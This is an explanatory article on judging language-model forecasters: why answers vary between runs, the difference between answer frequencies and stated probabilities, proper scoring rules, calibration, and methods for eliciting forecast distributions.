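# Judging the forecasting skill of language models whose answers vary from run to run

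## What is the forecast when a model answers differently each time?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. It answers a question by producing a likely continuation of what the user has typed. People now ask such models about the future, such as whether a bill will pass or how many cars a company will deliver next quarter. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, define forecasting as assigning probabilities to future events. Judging a model on that definition involves comparing its probabilities with what happened. Because the same model often gives a different answer when asked the same question in the same words, an evaluator must first decide which of its answers, or what summary of them, counts as its forecast.

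### Where the variation comes from

A language model breaks text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. In Anthropic's Claude models, a token represents about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token it could produce next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. An answer of a few hundred words takes hundreds of draws, and each draw changes the text that all later draws depend on. A run is one complete attempt at a question, from the user's prompt to the final answer. A model that reasons before it answers may begin with the contractor's missed deadlines in one run and with the contractor's reassurances in another, and reach a different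 answer as a result.

A setting named temperature controls how much chance enters each draw. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, as the programming site Real Python explains. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score of token *i* and *T* the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

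If only two tokens are possible and their probabilities are 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1, they become 84% and 16% at a temperature of 0.5, and 60% and 40% at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches 100%, so "temperature zero" has come to mean that the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

Setting the temperature to zero should make every run identical, but in practice it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that a large open model produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

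The cause is rounding combined with changing server load. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> as 0, but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is and affects the order of the additions. The scores therefore shift slightly from one request to the next, which matters only when two tokens are almost tied. When the researchers substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that models that write out long reasoning are more affected, because a rounding difference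 in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

Temperature zero still removes most of the variation, and *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models' language skills, uses it for that reason. But the option is becoming less available. Some reasoning models don't accept the setting, and Real Python notes that Anthropic's programming interface rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Making an answer repeatable also doesn't make it more accurate. If a model's next token is "yes" with probability 60% and "no" with 40%, temperature zero gives "yes" every time and hides the 40% chance of "no". *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in models, quotes Miller's warning that a lower temperature may reduce variance only "by injecting bias into the estimator".

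Web search adds a further source of variation. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on a research agent, reports that sending 100 queries to Google twice gave noticeably different results after a short interval and larger differences after a week. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's Deep Research agent one cybersecurity prompt ten times. Each report cited around 80 web pages, and a typical pair of reports had about two of them in common. The study covered one system and one open-ended prompt, and it can't separate differences in the search results from differences in how the model used them. Still, two runs that read almost entirely different pages are hardly forecasting from the same evidence. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system that searches the web, describes individual forecast runs as "unstable".

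Forecasts don't always vary much from run to run. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) used a model to generate a forecast for comparison with each of 6,075 survey responses, repeating each request three times with identical input. About 96% of the variance in the forecasts was between survey responses, and the rest was between repeated calls. That percentage depends partly on how much the cases differ from one another, so it can be high even when individual forecasts change by amounts that matter. Still, the result suggests that run-to-run variation is worth measuring for each task and system, and that it may turn out to be small.

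### Three things that all go by the name of "the forecast"

Suppose the Kesterby bridge has closed for repairs, and somebody asks a model, in ten separate runs, to name the month it will reopen and to give the probability that it reopens in February.

| Run | Month named | Stated probability of February |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February | 35% |
| 2 | February | 30% |
| 3 | March | 25% |
| 4 | February | 40% |
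| 5 | February | 30% |
| 6 | April | 20% |
| 7 | February | 35% |
| 8 | February | 30% |
| 9 | March | 25% |
| 10 | February | 30% |

The middle column holds sampled answers. A sampled answer is the single definite outcome that one run named, such as "It will reopen in February" or "It will reopen on 28 February". The right-hand column holds stated probabilities, which the model writes as part of its text and which vary from run to run like the rest of it. Counting the answers in the middle column gives answer frequencies of 70% for February, 20% for March and 10% for April.

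The model's forecast for February depends on how we read its runs. Someone who saw only run 1 would report that the model predicts February. Its stated probabilities for February average 30% across runs, but it gives February as its answer in 70% of them.

These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. If every run gave February a probability of 30% and each other month less, February would still be the most likely month. All ten runs, if they had to name one month, would sensibly name February, and its answer frequency would be 100%. The frequency measures how reliably this model, with this prompt and these settings, answers "February". It also changes with the sampling temperature, which has no effect on the bridge. The stated probability is at least meant to be about the bridge, though its accuracy can be judged only against outcomes.

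Answer frequencies would work as probabilities if the model picked each answer with the probability it assigns to that outcome. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested something close to this, mostly on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They told the model to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70 and 30. Raising the temperature could not fix this. On some of their tasks, the leading token's score was 14 points ahead of the runner-up's. By the formula above, reaching a 70/30 split from that gap would take a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

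Describing a distribution is easy when the prompt has just supplied it, so Jang and colleagues' second experiment, on opinion surveys, is stronger evidence. The model played survey respondents with specified backgrounds. Jang and colleagues repeated some cases 50 times, and in 57% of those the model gave the same answer every time. Pooled answers, one from each of 100 such characters, missed the real survey results by 0.46, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 a complete mismatch. The percentages the model gave when asked directly missed by 0.22. Neither experiment involved forecasts, and runs that search the web and reason at length can diverge at many more points, so their answer frequencies may well be less lopsided. Still, the results are a good reason not to read "seven runs out of ten" as "70% likely".

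Estimating how often a model gives each answer takes some care. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) ran a model ten times on each prompt, extracted the final answer from each run, and treated two runs as agreeing when those answers matched, even if the surrounding text differed. It discarded cases in which fewer than five runs produced a usable answer. Ten runs give only a rough estimate. If seven of them answer "February", that result is compatible, at the 95% level, with a long-run frequency anywhere from about 40% to about 90%.

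A fuller reply to the Kesterby question would give a forecast distribution, which is a probability for every month, adding up to 100%. The stated probability of February is one entry in that distribution. A forecast can also come from a whole procedure rather than a single run. In the AIA Forecaster, several agents search and reason separately, and each gives a probability. A supervising model then looks for disagreements among them and makes further searches, and a statistical correction produces the final number. Other developers average the stated probabilities of several runs. In either case, the score applies to the whole procedure and may differ from the score a user would get by asking the underlying model once.

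### Questions and their resolution

A forecasting question must have an answer that will eventually be known. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election?" It also generates questions from databases by filling in a template, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. Some questions have a yes or no answer, some have a list of options, and some require a number.

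Most of the work of writing a question goes into the rules for settling it. "Will the Kesterby bridge reopen by 28 February?" is ambiguous if the council opens one lane to buses on the 27th and admits cars on 3 March. A careful author decides in advance what counts as reopening, whose announcement settles the matter and which time zone the deadline uses. A question reaches resolution when its outcome is settled under those rules and scoring can begin. The outcome of a yes-or-no question is usually recorded as 1 or 0. Even experienced authors fail to write adequate rules fairly often. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* reports that organizers annul roughly 8% of questions on Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts on questions of public interest, because of ambiguity or other problems.

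Paleka and colleagues think the best way to test a forecaster is to ask questions that nobody can answer yet, then score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. This can take months or years, so many researchers instead ask models about past events and try to hide the outcomes from them. However, the outcomes can leak through the training data or through search results with wrong dates.

### What skill means

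Suppose the Kesterby bridge reopens in March. Only runs 3 and 9 gave the right month, but the same model produced all ten runs, so it would be strange to judge its skill from run 3 or run 1 alone. The stated probabilities are no better as evidence. A forecast of 30% for February leaves 70% for everything else, so a March reopening is no surprise. A February reopening would not have shown the forecast to be wrong either, since events with a true probability of 30% happen three times in ten.

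A single outcome is weak evidence about which forecaster to trust. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and another gives it 60%, and exactly one of them has the right probability, with each equally likely to be that one. If the event happens, the odds in favor of the first forecaster become 7 to 6, which raises the chance that the first has the right probability from 50% to about 54%. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

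A forecaster has skill if it does better than a baseline over many questions and would do so again on new ones. A baseline is a simple forecast that takes no special ability to make, such as 50% on every question, the past rate of similar events, or the current price in a betting market.

How good a score looks depends heavily on the baseline. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better and a forecaster who always says 50% gets exactly 0.25. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* reports a score of 0.207 for the Metaculus community of human forecasters on yes-or-no questions about AI, well below 0.25. But if only a fifth of the questions in a set resolved yes, a forecaster who knew that rate and always said 20% would score 0.16, and 0.207 would be poor by comparison.

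Requiring a result to repeat also guards against mistaking a lucky guess for skill. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 answering a long list of questions about American politics in 2025, when the presidential election is still an even bet. The forecaster could pick a winner and answer every question as if that candidate had already won. Half the time it would score superbly, and half the time it would fail completely. This gives it a much better chance of ranking first than reporting its uncertainty honestly would. Nearly all the answers depend on who wins that one election, so even a superb score on many questions is little evidence that the forecaster would do well at the next one.

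Two public tests apply these ideas to language models, and both ask for probabilities rather than named outcomes. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, continually draws new questions from databases, forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. It scores models alongside members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. In FutureEval, Metaculus gives most of its open questions to all the major models, using one simple, fixed prompt, and ranks the models as the questions resolve. Metaculus also runs tournaments for forecasting bots built by outside developers, and a hand-picked group of human "Pro Forecasters" answers some of the same questions for comparison.

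## Which scores reward an honest probability?

Some scoring formulas reward a forecaster for stating a probability other than its best estimate. People might exploit such a formula deliberately, but a language model can end up misstating its estimates, for example by exaggerating them, without any intent. This can happen if developers train the model on the score or choose it from many candidates because it scored well.

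Brier (1950) wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that the verification of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, partly because nobody could agree on a scale of goodness. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier as the first to look for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

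### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula *S*(*P*, *y*) that turns a forecast distribution *P* and an outcome *y* into a number. Suppose the forecaster's real belief is the distribution *Q*, but it reports *P*. Write *S*(*P*, *Q*) for the score it should then expect, which is the average of *S*(*P*, *y*) over outcomes drawn from *Q*. If lower scores are better, the rule is proper when

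*S*(*Q*, *Q*) ≤ *S*(*P*, *Q*) for every *P* and *Q*

and strictly proper when the two sides are equal only if *P* = *Q*. (If higher scores are better, the inequality turns round.) Under a proper rule, honesty never does worse in expectation than any other report. Under a strictly proper rule, every other report does worse.

The proof for the Brier score takes one line of algebra. Let an event have probability *q* and let the forecaster report *p*. The event happens with probability *q*, and the score is then (1 − *p*)². Otherwise it is *p*². The expected score is

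*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster cannot change *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise. So only the honest report gives the lowest expected score.

The log score is ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, and higher is better. Its expected value is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which has slope *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) in *p*. The slope is positive when *p* is below *q* and negative when *p* is above it, so the expected score is highest only at *p* = *q*, and the log score is strictly proper too.

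The table gives expected scores for an event with a true probability of 0.7. The last column gives the linear score, which equals the probability the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome.

| Reported probability | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Linear score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 |

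If an event has a 70% chance of happening, reporting 100% gives an expected log score of minus infinity, because the event might not happen and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. No number of later successes can make up for one such failure. Under the Brier score, reporting 100% makes the expected score only 0.09 worse than reporting 70%.

The linear score is improper because a forecaster does best by claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, tested it on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The five runs were too similar: their average was typically off by 3.30 millibars, while their spread implied an error of about 2.13. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by various factors to find which gave the best average score. Four proper scores were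 best when the spread was widened by factors of 1.62 to 2.41. The linear score was best at a factor of 0.05, which would turn an overconfident forecast into a nearly certain one.

### Forecasts with many possible outcomes

For a question with several options, the Brier score adds up the squared differences for all of them. On a yes-or-no question, this gives twice the score from the simpler formula, so published scores are directly comparable only if the evaluators used the same version.

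When the answer is a number, forecasters commonly use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the number will be at most *x*, and **1**{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 if the actual number *y* is at most *x* and 0 if not. The score is the Brier score for the question "Will the number be at most *x*?", added up over every possible *x*. A lower score is better.

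Suppose a model forecasts how long the Kesterby bridge will stay closed, giving 50% to four weeks, 30% to six weeks and 20% to ten weeks. The bridge reopens after six. Between four and six weeks, the forecast gave a 50% probability that the bridge would already be open, but it was still closed. That error of 0.5 contributes 0.5² × 2 = 0.50 to the CRPS. Between six and ten weeks, the forecast gave an 80% probability that the bridge would be open, and it was. The error of 0.2 contributes 0.2² × 4 = 0.16. The error is zero before four weeks and after ten, so the CRPS is 0.66 weeks. A forecast of four weeks alone would have scored 2 weeks, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is the size of its error.

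*Ensemble forecasts*, a documentation page for the scoringrules software library, also gives an equivalent formula. It takes the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome, then subtracts half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. In the bridge example, that is 1.80 − 1.14, which is again 0.66. The formula also works on a set of sampled numbers, though small sets raise a separate problem.

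Unlike the log score, the CRPS depends on how far the wrong answers were from the right one. If the model had put its last 20% on twenty weeks instead of ten, its CRPS would have worsened to 1.06. Its log score would not have changed, because it would still have given 30% to the right answer.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Many evaluations also report accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster's most likely outcome came true. Gneiting and Raftery classify accuracy as a proper but not strictly proper score. For an event with a true probability of 70%, reports of 51%, 70% and 100% all count as "yes" and have an expected accuracy of 70%, so the honest report scores as well as the other two but no better. On events that happen 5% of the time, a forecaster that always says "no" is 95% accurate, whether it puts the probability at 0% or 49%. Paleka and colleagues recommend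 accuracy only as a sanity check.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of the events they describe. Evaluators usually sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of its questions that resolved yes. The average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of forecasts, is the expected calibration error. Calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the individual questions.

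Paleka and colleagues use a papal election to show that a worse-calibrated forecaster can be more useful. Their example has 100 cardinals and a separate question about each one's chances. A forecaster that gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of them becomes pope. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. The second forecaster is far more useful, but it is worse calibrated because 20% of its front-runners won, not 10%, and none of the other 95 did.

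The Brier score does favor the better-informed forecaster here, by 0.0085 to 0.0099. The log score favors it too, by −0.032 to −0.056.

The uniform 1% forecast lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen question that resolved yes had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that resolved no, with ties counting half. Uniform forecasts get 0.5, while the forecaster with five front-runners gets 0.98. Discrimination isn't enough on its own either. The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability doesn't change it.

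Proper scores combine calibration and discrimination. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a decomposition in which the expected score, where lower is better, equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty here is the score of a forecaster that always states the overall rate of yes answers.

Take 100 questions, of which 30 resolve yes. A forecaster says 80% on 40 of them, where 24 events happen, and 10% on the other 60, where six happen. For the Brier score, the parts are:

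- Miscalibration: the 80% forecasts should have been 60%, so this is 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.016.
- Discrimination: the two groups really had rates of 60% and 10%, against 30% overall, so this is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.060.
- Uncertainty: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210.

The Brier score is 0.016 − 0.060 + 0.210 = 0.166. This forecaster is overconfident, but it still beats a perfectly calibrated one that gives 30% every time and scores 0.210. Correcting the overconfidence would lower the first forecaster's score to 0.150.

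Meteorologists often express such a comparison as a skill score, which is the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removed. Here that is 1 − 0.166/0.210, or about 21%. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent questions grows, so the problem matters mainly for small tests.

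### Where proper rules disagree

The true probabilities are the best possible forecast under every strictly proper rule. But these rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that this can happen even with unlimited data.

Suppose each event in a long series has a true probability of 5%. One forecaster always says 0.1% and another always says 12%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.050 and 0.052, so the forecaster who says 0.1% does slightly better. Their expected log scores are −0.35 and −0.23, so the one who says 12% does much better. Whether it is worse to call a 5% risk negligible or to more than double it depends on how people will use the forecast.

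Suppose a town puts up flood barriers whenever the forecast probability of a flood exceeds *c*, the cost of the barriers as a fraction of the damage they would prevent. If it puts them up and no flood comes, it wastes *c*. If it doesn't and a flood comes, it loses 1 − *c* more than it needed to. Gneiting and Raftery, building on a theorem of Schervish, show that under mild conditions a proper score for yes-or-no questions is equivalent to a weighted sum of such losses over all thresholds. Proper scores differ only in the weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives threshold *c* a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 1%.

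The log score is very sensitive to forecasts near 0% and 100%. If something happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.9801 and the log score is −4.6. After a forecast of 0.01%, the Brier score barely changes, to 0.9998, but the log score falls to −9.2. In the air pressure study, the best forecast spread was wider under the log score than under the other three proper scores. Gneiting and Raftery attribute this to occasions when the five weather runs nearly coincided and the actual pressure lay well outside them.

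The Brier score has the opposite weakness. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about even bets and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the even bets scores about 0.125. One that knows nothing about the rare events beyond their 5% base rate, but improves its score on the even bets from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.1. Lower is better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, even though the first is more useful to someone who mainly wants warning of rare disasters.

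To prevent one forecast from ruining an average log score, evaluators often clip extreme probabilities, for example by treating anything below 0.1% as 0.1%. The worst score is then about −6.9. Clipping at 1% would make it about −4.6, so published log scores are hard to interpret without knowing the clipping level. The clipped rule is still proper, but it is no longer strictly proper at the extremes, because it gives a forecast of one in a million the same score as a forecast of one in a thousand.

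Switching to another proper rule won't solve every problem with extreme events. For forecasts of a number, Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, under weak conditions, two distributions can have almost the same expected score and still differ in their tails, which hold the most extreme values. Good average scores are therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast the size of the largest floods.

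### When the recorded answer is wrong

Proper scores reward honest probabilities on the assumption that the evaluator records outcomes correctly. Paleka and colleagues report that Polymarket, a prediction market, has repeatedly resolved questions mistakenly or controversially. In earlier work, they found that an automated system that settled questions by searching the web got 1–5% of them wrong.

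Under the log score, an honest forecast can have a worse expected score than a dishonest one if the evaluator records even a small share of outcomes incorrectly. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1%, and the evaluator records the wrong answer 2% of the time. The chance of a recorded "yes" is then about 2.1%, almost all of it from mistakes. An honest forecast of 0.1% has an expected log score of −0.146, while a forecast of 2.1% gets −0.102. The Brier score also favors the 2.1% forecast, but only by 0.0004. Both rules reward forecasting the probability of what the evaluator will record.

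Paleka and colleagues prove a more general result about clamping, in which a forecaster moves any probability below some level *t* up to *t*, and any above 1 − *t* down to 1 − *t*. They assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each recorded outcome is wrong with probability η. An honest forecaster's expected log score is −(½ + η). The best clamping level is

*t* = 2η / (1 + 2η)

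and it improves the score by 2η − ln(1 + 2η), which is positive for any error rate between zero and one half. With 2% of outcomes wrong, the forecaster should never go below 3.8% or above 96.2%.

The gain in that case is less than 0.001 because few questions in this imagined set have true probabilities near 0 or 1. It would be larger in a set where most outcomes are nearly certain, and a cautious model could then outscore a better-informed one partly because of mistakes in the answer key. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration together.

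### One model trained under five proper rules

Developers can also use a scoring rule to train a model. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of proper rule matters. They trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on the same 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. Each question came with summaries of articles published before a cutoff date, and its outcome became known only after that date.

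The training directly used run-to-run variation. The model answered each question in eight separate runs, and the scoring rule graded each run's stated probability. Training then made the reasoning in above-average runs more likely and the reasoning in below-average runs less likely. The versions differed only in their scoring rule.

Besides the log and Brier scores, Turtel and colleagues used three others. The spherical score divides *p*, the probability given to the outcome that occurred, by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). The other two belong to a family of scores in which the designer chooses how much weight each threshold gets. Beta(2,8) puts most of the weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) concentrates it around 50%.

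The test consisted of 965 new questions with five runs each, and the table's scores treat every run as a separate forecast.

| Rule used in training | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
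| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

About 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes, so always stating that rate would have given a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model beat this, and all five kinds of training improved its score further. Brier training improved it by 0.021, with a 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.031.

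The differences between the trained versions are much less certain. The Brier-trained version has the best Brier score and the log-trained version the best log score. But when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times for each of these two rules, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training, the log-trained models did slightly better on both scores. They averaged 0.1651 on the Brier score against 0.1662, and the two groups had identical average AUCs. The Brier scores of the three Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider gap than the one between the best four rules in the table. Training on a rule also didn't reliably produce the best model by that rule. The Brier-trained version beat the spherical-trained one on the spherical score and the Beta(8,8)-trained one on the Beta(8,8) score.

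The choice between log and Brier scores seems to have affected calibration. The log-trained models had an average calibration error of 0.043 over the three repetitions, compared with 0.066 for the Brier-trained models, although one log-trained model did no better than the Brier group. Turtel and colleagues also found that the two groups' errors divided differently into bias, information and noise.

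Beta(8,8) did clearly worse than the other rules on most measures, and its calibration error was almost as large as the untrained model's. The likely reason is that it gives very little weight to thresholds near 0% or 100%. Its weight at 5% is less than a hundred-thousandth of its weight at 50%, so a model gains almost nothing by learning to tell a 2% event from an 8% one, and many of the questions were about unlikely events. The rule is strictly proper, like the others, but with limited training, such a small incentive may have no visible effect. Turtel and colleagues used the same training settings for all five rules and trained the Beta(8,8) version only once, so unsuitable settings or bad luck could also explain part of its deficit.

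## How can a model's full distribution be drawn out?

A proper scoring rule can grade only the probabilities a forecaster reports, but a model may answer an ordinary question by naming just one outcome. To get the full forecast distribution, an evaluator has to ask for it or reconstruct it from the model's other output, though some reconstructions measure the model's habits more than its forecast.

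### Asking for probabilities

The simplest method is to ask for one number. Metaculus gives its in-house bots a news summary and a prompt of about 30 lines. Before answering a yes-or-no question, the model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. It is advised to put extra weight on the status quo, and must give a probability on the last line of its answer. The prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) also requires the model to give the base rate if it can't answer, rather than decline. The evaluator then always gets a number, but can't tell from the number alone whether it reflects any evidence about the case.

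The exact wording of the prompt seems to matter little. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena, a test that takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Shortening the prompt, lengthening it or having another model rewrite it changed the Brier scores of five models by less than about 0.01. The researchers also asked separately for the probabilities of Yes and No, which should add up to 100% but may not. If a model gives 70% for Yes and 40% for No, the second answer implies 60% for Yes, and averaging the two gives 65%. This correction improved calibration for four of the five models, which suggests that they tended to overrate Yes.

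For a question with several possible answers, the evaluator can ask the model for the probability of each. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) uses a prompt that lists the outcomes, with an instruction not to invent others. If exactly one outcome can happen, the probabilities should add up to 100%, and the evaluator can rescale them if they don't. Rescaling would be a mistake when several answers can be true, as with a question about which leaders a president will meet this year. The list also needs an "other" option unless it covers every possibility.

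Asking a model about all the answers may make it less overconfident. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which doing so lowered Brier scores on several sets of questions, especially for smaller models. But it made one small model worse on mathematics problems, and a method that helps with questions of fact may not help with forecasts.

### A petrol price, asked in two ways

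One of Metaculus's questions in spring 2026 asked for the average US price of regular gasoline in April. No list of options can cover every price, so a forecaster can give quantiles instead. The 10% quantile is the price that the outcome has a 10% chance of falling at or below. Suppose a model gives these:

| Quantile | Price per gallon |
|---|---|
| 10% | $3.70 |
| 25% | $3.85 |
| 50% | $4.00 |
| 75% | $4.15 |
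| 90% | $4.40 |

Joining the points with straight lines produces a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the price will be at or below any chosen level. For example, $4.10 is two-thirds of the way from $4.00 to $4.15, so the probability of a price at or below it is two-thirds of the way from 50% to 75%, or about 67%. The probability of a higher price is therefore about 33%.

The evaluator must check that the prices rise with the quantiles, since a 75% quantile below the 50% quantile would imply a negative probability. They also need a rule for the tails, because these five answers leave 20% of the probability outside the range from $3.70 to $4.40 without showing how far out it extends. Asking for the 1% and 99% quantiles as well would help.

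The actual price was $4.103, at about the 67% point of this imaginary forecast. *OpenEstimate* (2025) explains that, over many questions, a calibrated model's quantiles should contain the outcomes at the stated rates, so about a tenth of outcomes should fall below its 10% quantiles.

Now suppose the evaluator runs the same model ten times and asks for a single price. It answers $4.00 five times, $3.95 twice, $4.05 twice and $4.10 once. Treating the answer frequencies as probabilities gives a very different forecast:

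| Price | Probability at or below it, from quantiles | Share of sampled answers at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| $3.85 | 25% | 0% |
| $4.00 | 50% | 70% |
| $4.10 | 67% | 100% |
| $4.15 | 75% | 100% |

The actual price was higher than all ten answers. As with the months the model gave for the Kesterby bridge, the spread of the answers shows only how much the model's best guess changes from run to run, not how much the price might change.

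Repeated sampling makes more sense if the prompt doesn't ask for a best guess. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), the prompt is a series of past values with no instructions, and the model continues it ten times. Each continuation can serve as one possible future, although the ten may vary less than real futures would.

*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) describes a probe, a small additional model trained to estimate the quantiles of a language model's numerical answers from that model's internal state, without generating the answers. This can save many runs, but the probe estimates the distribution of the model's answers, so it has the same weakness as counting them.

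### Reading token probabilities

If the software provides token probabilities, an evaluator can read how likely the model is to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". These probabilities give the answer frequencies for that prompt without repeated runs, at least when the model answers immediately.

If a model reasons before it answers, the probability it gives an answer is conditional on the reasoning that led to it, as Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flipping Against All Odds*. After writing three paragraphs about the contractor's reliability and concluding that the bridge will reopen on time, a model may give "Yes" a probability of 99%. Another run might reason differently and give "No" 99%, so the probability from one run doesn't show the model's full distribution.

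Predictable wording in longer answers can also distort the measured probability. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) averages the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Suppose a ten-token answer starts with "Yes" at 60%, and each of the other nine tokens has a probability of 99%. The average is about 95%, which mostly reflects how predictable the words after "Yes" are.

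When the answer is a number, the evaluator can find its probability by multiplying the probabilities of its successive digits. Doing this for every possible number gives the full distribution. But nearby numbers can differ greatly as text. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) gives the example of 0999 and 1000, which differ at every digit. A model that splits its probability between two first digits may therefore give high probability to two distant ranges and little to the values between them.

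### The gap between describing and sampling

GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split between A and B, but it always answered A. Jang and colleagues tried ten prompts on five distributions of this kind to see whether better instructions would help. In eight prompts, they asked for one answer per call, most with extra help such as examples, a warning about bias or a procedure to follow. The average errors for these prompts ranged from 0.43 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 a complete mismatch. In the other two, they asked the model to describe the distribution, either in percentages or as a list of examples, and the average error was 0.03 for both.

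One of the failed prompts told the model to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and then convert it into an answer. For the 70/30 split, any number up to 0.7 meant A. In 200 calls, the model's numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. The model applied the rule correctly, but its numbers were not random. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When Jang and colleagues ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

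The lists worked because the model could adjust each entry to the ones before it. Ten separate calls produced lists of 20 in almost the same order, so the entries were not independent draws.

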